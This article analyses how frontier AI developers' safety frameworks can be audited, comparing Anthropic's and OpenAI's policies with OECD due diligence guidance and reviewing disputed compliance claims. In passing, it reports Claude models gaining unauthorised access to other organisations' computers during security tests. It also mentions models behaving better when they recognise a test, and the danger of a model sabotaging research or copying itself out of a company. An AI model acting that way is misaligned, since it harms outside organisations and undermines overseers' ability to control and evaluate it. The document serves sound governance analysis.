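# Auditing the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

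## What a safety framework promises and what an audit can check

A frontier AI safety framework is a document published by a frontier developer, a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The company states in it which severe risks it tests for, at what level of capability it acts, and what it then does. The risks are usually catastrophic, such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. In an audit, an independent body with access to non-public evidence examines whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

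### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework.

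At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the commitments also include reviews of internal accountability and governance. They report that 12 companies had published a framework as of May 2025. The number has probably grown since, because lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the same idea.

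### What one framework contains

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 sets four capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which stronger safeguards become due. Two concern chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a novel weapon of this kind without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe through sabotage.

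The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the hardest to measure. For now Anthropic tests it only on AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and even greater acceleration is likely to follow. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. The gains of two such years multiply, so a year at double speed brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

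Developers choose different thresholds. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, but OpenAI has one that does. In a September 2026 post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards that include filters to block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who may bypass those filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. For automated research, it plans to log all critical internal development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

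The policy is much less specific about tests. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months with the evaluations it ran, their results, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

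The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its original pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it did so partly because it thought one company's promise made little sense if competitors raced ahead. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. OpenAI has also been revising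 its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

An auditor has to read a safety framework closely because some of its statements bind the company more than others. Anthropic commits outright to publishing Risk Reports, but it describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects, as goals and "not hard commitments". The most demanding standards in the policy are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An auditor therefore cannot count a departure from these recommendations as a breach, even though a casual reader may take them for promises.

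### Self-assessment, audit, certification and due diligence

In a self-assessment the company examines itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page of policy updates that includes one from October 2024, in which it went through its first year under the policy and named four shortfalls:

- It had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
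- Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these faults, and the disclosure is useful evidence, but the same company both found the faults and judged that all of them posed minimal risk.

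Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a more recent case. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for breaking its own filters that would work at least as well as the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants. Anthropic built the system, compared it with the bounty results, and declared the goal complete in October, ahead of the January 2027 target. The claim may well be true, but it is self-declared compliance, a company's own statement that it has met a commitment, with no independent check.

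In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for third-party audits in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Without that access, the work is closer to commentary than to verification. Homewood and colleagues prefer to call an examination of a company against its own rules a "review", and keep "audit" for more formal work, often against legal duties, which usually gives a higher level of assurance. The line between the two is not sharp, and the public can learn more from a review with good access than from an audit without it.

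Certification is narrower. A certifier compares a company with a published standard and issues a certificate if it conforms. Anthropic, for instance, holds one for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. The Korea Times opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also obtained a "responsible AI" certification after an independent audit. It mentions this alongside four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The certification and the incidents are compatible, because a certificate of this sort usually concerns how a company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still build a model that behaves in unwanted ways.

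Due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for the harm it may cause or be linked to. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, has divided this process into steps. An audit is one check within the process and cannot replace it.

### Compliance, adequacy and effect

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model before release on 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and to add a filter if the model answers more than 60 correctly. A new model answers 45 correctly, and the developer releases it without a filter.

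A compliance review examines whether the developer did what its own framework says. The reviewer would check whether staff ran the test before the release, whether they ran it on the same model that customers received, and whether the true score is 45. If the records confirm all this, the developer passes.

Suppose the questions test textbook knowledge, but a novice in a laboratory mostly needs help when an experiment fails. A model that scores 45 may already be very good at giving that help. Or suppose the testers asked each question only once and never prompted the model to reason step by step, the sort of weakness Anthropic found in some of its own evaluations in 2024. In either case, the developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model. An adequacy review could catch this because it examines whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably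 low. Homewood and colleagues also count how a company implements its framework as part of adequacy, so the review would cover a sound test that was run badly, even if the framework doesn't specify how to run it.

The opposite result is also possible. An evaluation that ends three days late breaks a rule, and almost certainly endangers nobody.

Whether risk fell is a separate question, and much harder to answer. Suppose the developer improves its test and adds the filter, and a year passes without an attack. Such attacks are so rare that a year without one was likely anyway. A would-be attacker blocked by the filter could also have switched to another company's model, leaving the total risk about the same even though the developer had reduced the risk from its own product. Anthropic makes a related argument in its policy, that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers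 and that a pause by the careful ones could let the least careful set the pace. Measuring a framework's effect requires knowing what would have happened without it, which neither a compliance review nor an adequacy review establishes.

Compliance is also harder to interpret when a developer rewrites its framework. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have broken its commitment to pause if it had continued development when it could not provide the required safeguards. The 2026 version may permit the same conduct, depending on what competitors are doing. A reviewer could truthfully report full compliance in both years even though the standard was different, so a finding of compliance means little unless it names the version and the reader knows what changed.

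Anthropic has promised two outside checks, which divide along similar lines. About once a year, it will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The second check, in which outside experts comment on the reasoning in its Risk Reports and on the level of risk, is closer to a review of adequacy. Anthropic must arrange it only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk.

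### Why public documents cannot settle these questions

In the invented case above, an outsider would see a published score of 45 and perhaps a paragraph on method. The test logs, the identity of the model tested, emails about whether to rerun the test and the record of who approved the release would stay inside the company. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They also accept that much of this material is legitimately secret. A full account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous, and training details are valuable to competitors and thieves. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for cutting material from its public Risk Reports. It commits to disclosing that each cut exists, though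 its stated reason may be very general.

Even inside the company, senior managers, directors and staff on other projects often cannot tell whether others are following the framework, as Homewood and colleagues note, so an independent check is useful to them too.

Access alone would not be enough for most readers to check a developer's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models will not commit serious sabotage. The argument depends on several linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. A lay reader can follow this argument, but judging whether "very unlikely" is right requires knowing how tests for misalignment can fail, for example when a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it.

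The automated-research threshold shows how hard it can be to check a safety commitment from public documents. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had published a safety document for its newest released model, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the policy requires outside review when a particular model crosses the threshold, and it is not obvious from the two documents whether that duty has begun.

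One outside group, the AI-testing nonprofit METR, was able to compare the public and private evidence on this point. It spent about eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. The policy uses a different measure, but METR's estimate is relevant to it. METR had read both versions of the August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*. Nobody with only the public version could have established that. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the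 company's founders, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

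## The OECD due diligence steps applied to an AI developer

The OECD has published more than one list of due diligence steps, and the lists are easy to confuse. Its guidance for companies that use minerals from conflict areas includes an independent audit, but its guidance for AI companies does not. Both are voluntary, so neither obliges an AI developer to hire an auditor. An auditor can still use both, because the minerals guidance describes in detail how to run such an audit and the AI guidance describes what the developer should have been doing beforehand.

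### Five steps and six

OECD governments adopted the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Supply Chains of Minerals* in 2011 to keep companies from financing armed groups or profiting from forced labour and other abuses at mines. The third edition (OECD, 2016) sets out five steps. The fourth is an independent audit of companies at particular points in the supply chain, which for tin, tantalum and tungsten are the smelters and refiners that turn ore into metal.

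In 2018 the OECD issued the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, which covers all industries and has six steps. It has a tracking step where the minerals guidance has an audit, and its last step is remediation, the repair of harm. JD Supra's *OECD Releases Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct* points out that the 2018 text adds to the minerals guidance and does not replace it.

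The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (February 2026) applies the six steps to AI. It is meant for companies that supply data, computing power or money to AI projects, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies that only use them. A frontier developer is mainly a builder, but it is also a user when its staff rely on its models for research.

| Minerals guidance | General guidance (2018) and AI guidance (2026) | Nearest match at a frontier developer |
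|---|---|---|
| 1. Set up strong management systems | 1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems | The safety framework and the officers responsible for it |
| 2. Identify and assess risks in the supply chain | 2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm | Capability evaluations and risk reports |
| 3. Design and carry out a response to those risks | 3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm | Safeguards, restricted access, delayed release |
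| 4. Have an independent third party audit due diligence at identified points | 4. Track implementation and results | Internal reviews and, at some developers, outside ones |
| 5. Report publicly on due diligence | 5. Communicate how the company addresses harm | Published risk reports |
| No separate step | 6. Provide for remediation or cooperate in it | None in the safety framework itself |

### Policy and management systems

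In the minerals guidance, the OECD asks each company to adopt a public policy, put experienced senior staff in charge of it and give them enough resources. Companies from the mine to the smelter also record which mine the ore came from, who handled it and what they paid to officials and armed groups. Smelters keep these records for at least five years. The OECD also recommends a complaints channel so that whistleblowers and people who live near the mines can warn the company of problems.

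The OECD gives AI companies similar advice. It suggests that senior managers oversee due diligence, that the board take broader responsibility for AI, and that staff have a procedure for raising concerns. It also suggests "risk-tolerance thresholds" to help a company grade risks by severity and likelihood and decide when to respond or investigate further.

A frontier developer's safety framework serves as the policy that the OECD steps call for, and Anthropic's also assigns roles to senior managers and the board. A framework's capability thresholds partly serve as risk-tolerance thresholds, but they are defined only by what a model can do. To estimate the level of risk, someone must also judge how many people would try to misuse the model and how well the safeguards would stop them.

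A smelter has less freedom than an AI developer in writing its policy. The minerals guidance contains a model policy that names conduct companies must not tolerate, including torture, forced labour and support for non-state armed groups. A smelter's policy should be consistent with this model, and the auditor compares the smelter's work with the OECD's standards, so the smelter cannot pass by weakening its own rules. The AI guidance has no equivalent model policy, so a review against a developer's framework is only as demanding as the framework.

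The smelter's chain of custody, its record of where its ore has been, also has a counterpart in AI. The OECD calls it traceability, a record of the data, code and processes behind a system, and considers it essential for auditing. For a safety test, this record would link the published score to the model version tested, the test settings and the version customers received. Without that record, a reviewer of the pathogen test in the earlier example could not confirm that the score of 45 belonged to the model on sale.

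### Identifying risks

A company that follows the minerals guidance first looks for red flags, such as ore that came from or passed through a conflict area, or ore from a country whose known reserves could hardly have yielded that much. When there is a red flag, companies on the mining side of the supply chain investigate conditions on the ground. They can send joint teams to establish who controls the mines and roads and who collects money there. They then compare the facts with the model policy and treat any reasonable inconsistency as a risk.

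The OECD asks AI companies to start with a broad survey of where their systems could do harm, then look more closely at the most significant risks. It judges severity by how grave the harm would be, how many people it would reach and whether it could be undone, and it also considers likelihood. Companies should look for risks, including theft of the model and misuse by their own staff, during development as well as before release. The OECD also recommends testing the tools a company uses to measure risk, which is good advice for frontier developers because their evaluations can miss a model's capabilities.

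Under the guidance, a company whose system poses some risks that are unlikely but very severe and others that are likely but milder should show that it monitors both and can respond to whichever it considers most significant at the time. The company ranks the risks itself, but it should be able to show that its method is credible. For instance, an auditor could ask why a framework has a threshold for biological weapons and none for cyberattacks, and expect a reasoned answer.

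A developer's capability evaluations and risk reports cover only part of this step. The OECD's examples include leaks of private data, heavy water use by data centres and psychological harm to workers who label disturbing images for training data. Safety frameworks usually omit these. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully and still do only a fraction of the due diligence that the OECD recommends.

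The OECD also asks companies to establish how they are involved in a harm, because their responsibilities depend on it:

- A company that causes harm should stop and repair it.
- A company that contributes substantially to harm should end its contribution, help repair the damage and use its influence over others involved.
- A company that is linked to harm only through a business partner should press that partner to act.

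If a model broke into another organisation's computers during a test, its developer would probably have caused the harm. The developer's role is less clear if a customer used the model to prepare a biological attack. The OECD gives the example of a company that sells software for monitoring workers. The seller contributes to harm if it supplies a firm with a record of illegal union-busting, because the software's intended use is likely to do harm, the software lacks safeguards and the buyer's history is a warning. The seller does not contribute if a university with no such history buys the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff.

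A frontier developer can argue that it is more like the seller in the university case, since it did not intend its model for weapons and had no reason to suspect the customer. That argument would be weak if the developer had released the model with poor filters after its own evaluations showed that the model could help with such an attack. The evaluation records would show what the developer could have foreseen, which is another reason for an auditor to see them in full.

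### Responding to risks

Under the minerals guidance, a company should immediately suspend or end its relationship with a supplier if it finds a reasonable risk that the supplier is linked to forced labour, war crimes or support for a non-state armed group. For other problems, such as illegal payments to public security forces, the company may keep buying while it works with the supplier on a plan. If there is no significant, measurable improvement within six months, it should stop buying for at least three months. An auditor can use dates and invoices to check whether the company followed these rules.

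The OECD offers AI companies a longer list of measures but no such deadlines. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller one first. Developers could also release a model in stages, filter outputs, check customers' identities, protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) and watch for insider threats. Before release, they should also have a response plan that specifies which events trigger action, who decides, and whether the agreed measures are binding.

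The OECD's firmest advice is to stop developing and deploying a system when serious harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, until the company can manage the risk. It also recommends a high bar for putting a harmful system back into use. Otherwise, it describes due diligence as a standard of improvement and does not expect companies to resolve every risk at once.

A safety framework can be more precise than this, because it attaches particular safeguards to particular thresholds. But frameworks differ from the OECD's approach when they make a company's response depend on its competitors. Anthropic's does this in its conditional promise to delay a model that has passed the automated-research threshold. The OECD writes that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others". Under the minerals policy, a company cannot justify continuing to buy from a supplier that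 supports an armed group by arguing that someone else would buy the ore.

In its defence, Anthropic could cite a different passage of the OECD guidance, which suggests that companies weigh a safety measure against other risks it might create and against the benefits of using the system. If a pause by a careful developer would let a careless one take the lead, the guidance allows the careful developer to count that as a risk of pausing. So a condition about competitors does not plainly conflict with the guidance. But the condition depends on a factual claim about what competitors would do, and an auditor should ask for evidence of that claim.

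### Audits and control points

In the minerals scheme, an independent auditor examines everything a smelter does to check its supply chain. The auditor reads a sample of the records, visits the smelter and some of its suppliers, and questions the team that collected evidence near the mines. The OECD also wants the auditor to consult local authorities, United Nations experts and civil society groups, who may know things the smelter doesn't. The auditor then decides whether the smelter's due diligence conforms to the guidance, and recommends improvements.

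The OECD's AI guidance covers auditing a developer's safety framework only as one example under the tracking step. It suggests that companies monitor their own commitments, for instance through "periodic internal or third-party reviews or audits", and communicate the results within the organisation. An internal review would be enough, and the company need not show it to anyone outside. The OECD also notes that not every example suits every company. Under remediation, the guidance mentions independent panels and lists algorithmic audits among the mechanisms that can help put harm right, but this is different from checking a company's precautions.

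Anthropic has promised a yearly outside check of its procedures, which is more than the OECD asks of AI companies. That check would still be much less thorough than the smelter's audit, in which the auditor also verifies the evidence behind the risk assessment.

The AI guidance does, however, give foundation models a role similar to that of smelters. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, and frontier developers make the most capable ones. The OECD lists them, along with semiconductor manufacturers and very large online platforms, among the possible "control points" in AI. A control point is a stage in a supply chain where a few companies handle what many others depend on, so checking those few companies covers much of the chain.

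Audits came to focus on smelters because metal generally cannot be traced back to a mine after smelting, and it ends up as small parts in many different products. A phone maker cannot inspect every mine, but it can find out which smelters it depends on and whether they check their suppliers. According to a 2022 OECD progress report, industry bodies with due diligence rules covered about 95% of world tantalum production, which suggests how much of a market this approach can reach.

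A bank that builds a customer assistant on a frontier model is in much the same position as the phone maker. It can test the finished assistant, but it cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model or the results of the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. One thorough examination of the developer could serve the bank and thousands of other customers.

The OECD recommends that customers concentrate their due diligence on control points, partly because these companies are usually already subject to audits, public reporting or regulation. But its guidance does not itself ask foundation model developers to have an independent audit. Where no law or contract requires one either, customers may be relying on an audit that nobody has carried out.

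### How far a developer resembles a smelter

The comparison between a smelter and a frontier AI developer fits their positions in the supply chain better than it fits what an auditor would examine. A smelter's auditor checks whether the smelter investigated other companies and responded to what it found. A frontier developer makes the product that creates the risk, tests it and interprets the results, so a smelter that owned all its mines would be a closer match.

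Auditing an AI developer is harder than auditing a smelter in one respect, because the auditor needs access to the model and the skill to test it, as well as the paperwork. But the developer has fewer excuses, because it can retrain, restrict or withhold its own model, while a smelter can only put pressure on a distant supplier.

Part of a developer's business resembles a smelter's. The developer may buy training data from contractors whose workers label text and images under poor conditions, and an auditor could examine that relationship much as auditors do in the minerals scheme. But safety frameworks cover other dangers, so this similarity helps little in auditing them.

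A more serious difference is that the auditor of an AI developer has less evidence to check. Abuses at a mine leave witnesses and payment records, and the United Nations often reports on them. If a smelter concludes that no armed group taxed a mine last year, its auditor can look for evidence that one did. When a developer concludes that its model is very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe, its auditor has no comparable record to check, and the absence of past catastrophes proves little because they are so rare. The auditor has to judge the developer's tests and argument, along with any smaller incidents and near misses the company has recorded.

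Customers also have less power over a developer. The OECD acknowledges that the few general-purpose AI developers may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from". A manufacturer that dislikes a smelter's audit report can often change smelters, but a company that has built its products around a frontier model may have few alternatives, and the developers of those alternatives may be no more open to inspection.

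Despite these differences, the minerals guidance's methods for sampling records, interviewing outsiders and testing a company's evidence would work at an AI developer. But auditors would not have the confidence that comes from comparing a risk assessment with events on the ground.

### Public reporting and remediation

Both texts ask companies to report publicly. Under the minerals guidance, a smelter reports every year on its policy, risk assessment and response, and publishes its audit report. It may withhold confidential business information, which the OECD defines narrowly as prices and supplier relationships, but it should give that information to any central body that the industry and governments set up to collect it.

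The OECD asks AI companies to publish information about their products, including what a system can do, where it is unsuitable, how the company tested it for harm, and attempts to get around its safeguards. But the exceptions are broad. A company may consider commercial secrecy, competition law and security when deciding what to publish, and it need not disclose anything that could endanger its competitive position unless withholding it would mislead investors.

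Anthropic's Risk Reports fit this step well. Many of its redactions probably do too, since details that could help other developers move faster are competitive information. These redactions would be harder to justify under the narrow definition in the minerals guidance. The bigger shortcoming is that no central body routinely receives the full version. METR's comparison of the public and private versions of the August report showed how useful such access can be.

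Remediation is a separate step in the AI guidance but not in the minerals guidance. Under the AI guidance, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should try to restore the people affected to the situation they would otherwise have been in. The remedies the OECD lists are compensation, medical and psychological care, apologies, and changes that prevent the harm from recurring, such as shutting the system down. Safety frameworks cover what a company does before a disaster, and compensation could not restore the victims of a successful biological attack to their earlier situation.

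The step is more relevant to smaller incidents. When Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests, the company could identify, inform and compensate the victims. An auditor checking how a developer handled this would have to look beyond the safety framework, to incident records and correspondence with the affected organisations.

### A voluntary text without a list of risks

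The AI guidance is voluntary because it elaborates the OECD's voluntary Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Governments have committed to promoting the Guidelines, but each company's first obligation is to obey the law of the countries where it works. Because those laws differ, the OECD presents the AI guidance as a common reference point. For each of the first five steps, the guidance lists related provisions in the EU's AI Act, Korea's AI law, the US government's risk management framework and many others. The list for remediation is much shorter and includes none of those three. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the OECD's website, calls the guidance an "internationally agreed, government-backed tool" for companies.

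Voluntary guidance can later become legally binding. The EU requires importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from conflict areas to follow the five due diligence steps in the OECD's minerals guidance. The OECD notes that similar expectations are entering other laws, but warns companies against treating its AI guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

The OECD also calls the guidance "risk-agnostic", meaning it does not prescribe which risks a company must deal with. The OECD says this is so that the text will "remain evergreen" as knowledge of AI changes, and it expects each company to identify its own priorities.

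In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that monitors the OECD's standards for companies, calls the guidance's failure to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI "a serious gap". The network still considers the guidance a useful resource because it applies the OECD's risk-based approach to AI. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* makes a similar complaint on behalf of trade unions, which had supported the project from the start.

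The text does name some risks, so the criticism is slightly too harsh if it suggests otherwise. It lists high-risk uses drawn from other frameworks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its examples include harm to workers and communities. But these are illustrations, so a developer that ignored one of them could say that it had set other priorities. An auditor would then have to challenge the reasoning behind that choice, rather than point to a rule as an auditor of a smelter can.

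Experience with minerals also gives the OECD's position some support. The model policy for minerals concentrates on conflict, serious human rights abuses and financial crime. By 2022 the OECD was reporting repeated calls to include environmental and labour issues, and it suggested reviewing the range of risks. A fixed list of AI risks from February 2026 would probably have aged much faster. The OECD could have avoided this problem by putting a short list in an annex and revising it regularly, which would have given auditors a standard to hold companies to in the meantime.

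### Complaints to a National Contact Point

The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises have a complaints procedure. Governments that have signed up to them maintain National Contact Points, offices that promote the Guidelines and help resolve disputes about whether a company has followed them. Any person or organisation can bring a case, which the OECD calls a "specific instance", to the office in a country where the company is based or operates. The case can concern the company's conduct anywhere in the world.

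The office can offer mediation or conciliation. When the case ends, it must publish a final statement, which may include recommendations. The procedure is consensual, so the office depends on the company's cooperation and, unlike a court, cannot order it to hand over documents or pay damages. Governments could strengthen these offices, but Ingrams's *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies* finds that the latest revision largely suggests improvements without requiring them.

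A complaint about a frontier developer would probably argue that its due diligence was inadequate. The complaint might not have to wait until harm occurs, since the Guidelines cover potential harm as well as actual harm. The developer would also have difficulty arguing that misuse is the customer's responsibility. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What’s new targeted update strengthens OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* explains that due diligence now clearly extends to harm caused by consumers and users.

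Most of the evidence is inside the company, as described earlier, but complainants could compare the developer's public framework with its public reports and ask about the gaps. At best, mediation could lead the developer to accept an independent audit, or the office could recommend one in its final statement. The developer would be free to refuse, but customers, investors and regulators could then read the recommendation and ask why.

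## How a developer's own statement of compliance can mislead

A developer judging whether it followed its own safety framework usually has a commercial reason to conclude that it did. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because it could have forced a costly slowdown once a model reached certain capabilities. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him and adds that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. The article takes its examples from the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their promises.

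A developer's statement about its own compliance can mislead without being a lie. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and has prohibited them from making misleading claims about their compliance.

### False, vague and narrow claims

False claims are easiest to catch when they can be compared with a public record. The Safe Harbor scheme, which until 2015 let American companies receive personal data from the European Union, relied on companies' own declarations that they followed its privacy principles. Outside reviewers compared companies' websites with the US government's public list of members and found hundreds of companies that falsely claimed to be on it. Few claims about AI safety frameworks can be checked as easily.

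In August 2025, the developer xAI promised in its safety framework not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If the framework contained no such exception, a claim that xAI had followed it would have been false, and readers could have checked this by comparing the model's score with the published limit.

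Other commitments are so vague that almost any conduct satisfies them. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which included "protecting children". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta credit for this because it worked with two child-protection organisations, but also noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta could truthfully claim to have kept the promise, but a parent who read the claim would probably expect more.

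A company can keep some promises without doing anything, because they don't apply to its products. The companies scored an average of 92% on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either.

A true statement can also cover less than its readers assume. Some customers may read a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI, as proof that the company's models are safe.

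The same confusion can arise when a developer has two frameworks. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's law took effect. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for, while its Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Keeping two documents can be sensible, since a company may hesitate to experiment with stricter rules if each one becomes a legal duty. But readers can learn little from a claim of legal compliance unless they know which document it refers to.

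A statement of compliance may also rely on tests too narrow to cover the system released. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, where its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on this new model from the start. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and an auditor could settle it by checking which model version was on Google's servers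 that week.

### Missing results and late explanations

Leaving out an unfavourable result is harder to detect, because an outsider has to know that the result exists. One documented case is the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which METR compared with the full version. Readers of the public version knew that Anthropic had cut something, but they couldn't know that the missing material would have made the report more worrying.

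A statement of compliance can also mislead about timing. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that reports on the strength of its safeguards would guide its deployment decisions. A report finished after a decision may be accurate without having guided it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely, rather than after. An auditor can check the order of events from the dates on drafts, test results and approvals, which usually don't appear in the published report.

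A company can also explain what its rule means only once it has acted on it. The best-documented example is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026. It was the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below "Critical". OpenAI said this was a precaution, because it was not certain that the model had reached "High" but could not rule it out.

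OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it will not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. To guard against customers who might use the model for attacks, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and restricted the accounts of suspicious users. The dispute concerns the separate danger that a model skilled at hacking might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while staff were using it.

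The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards against this second danger and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the text. OpenAI said the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

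OpenAI set out this interpretation in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber capability alone was enough. It promised clearer wording in future versions.

The evidence on how clear the wording was is mixed. About ten months before the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, summarised the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He listed safeguards against misalignment among the consequences of High cyber capability, for models in large-scale internal use, which matches the Midas Project's interpretation. But he added "probably", which helps OpenAI a little because it suggests that a careful reader with no stake in the answer was not quite sure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group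 Encode, read the documents after the release and found no ambiguity.

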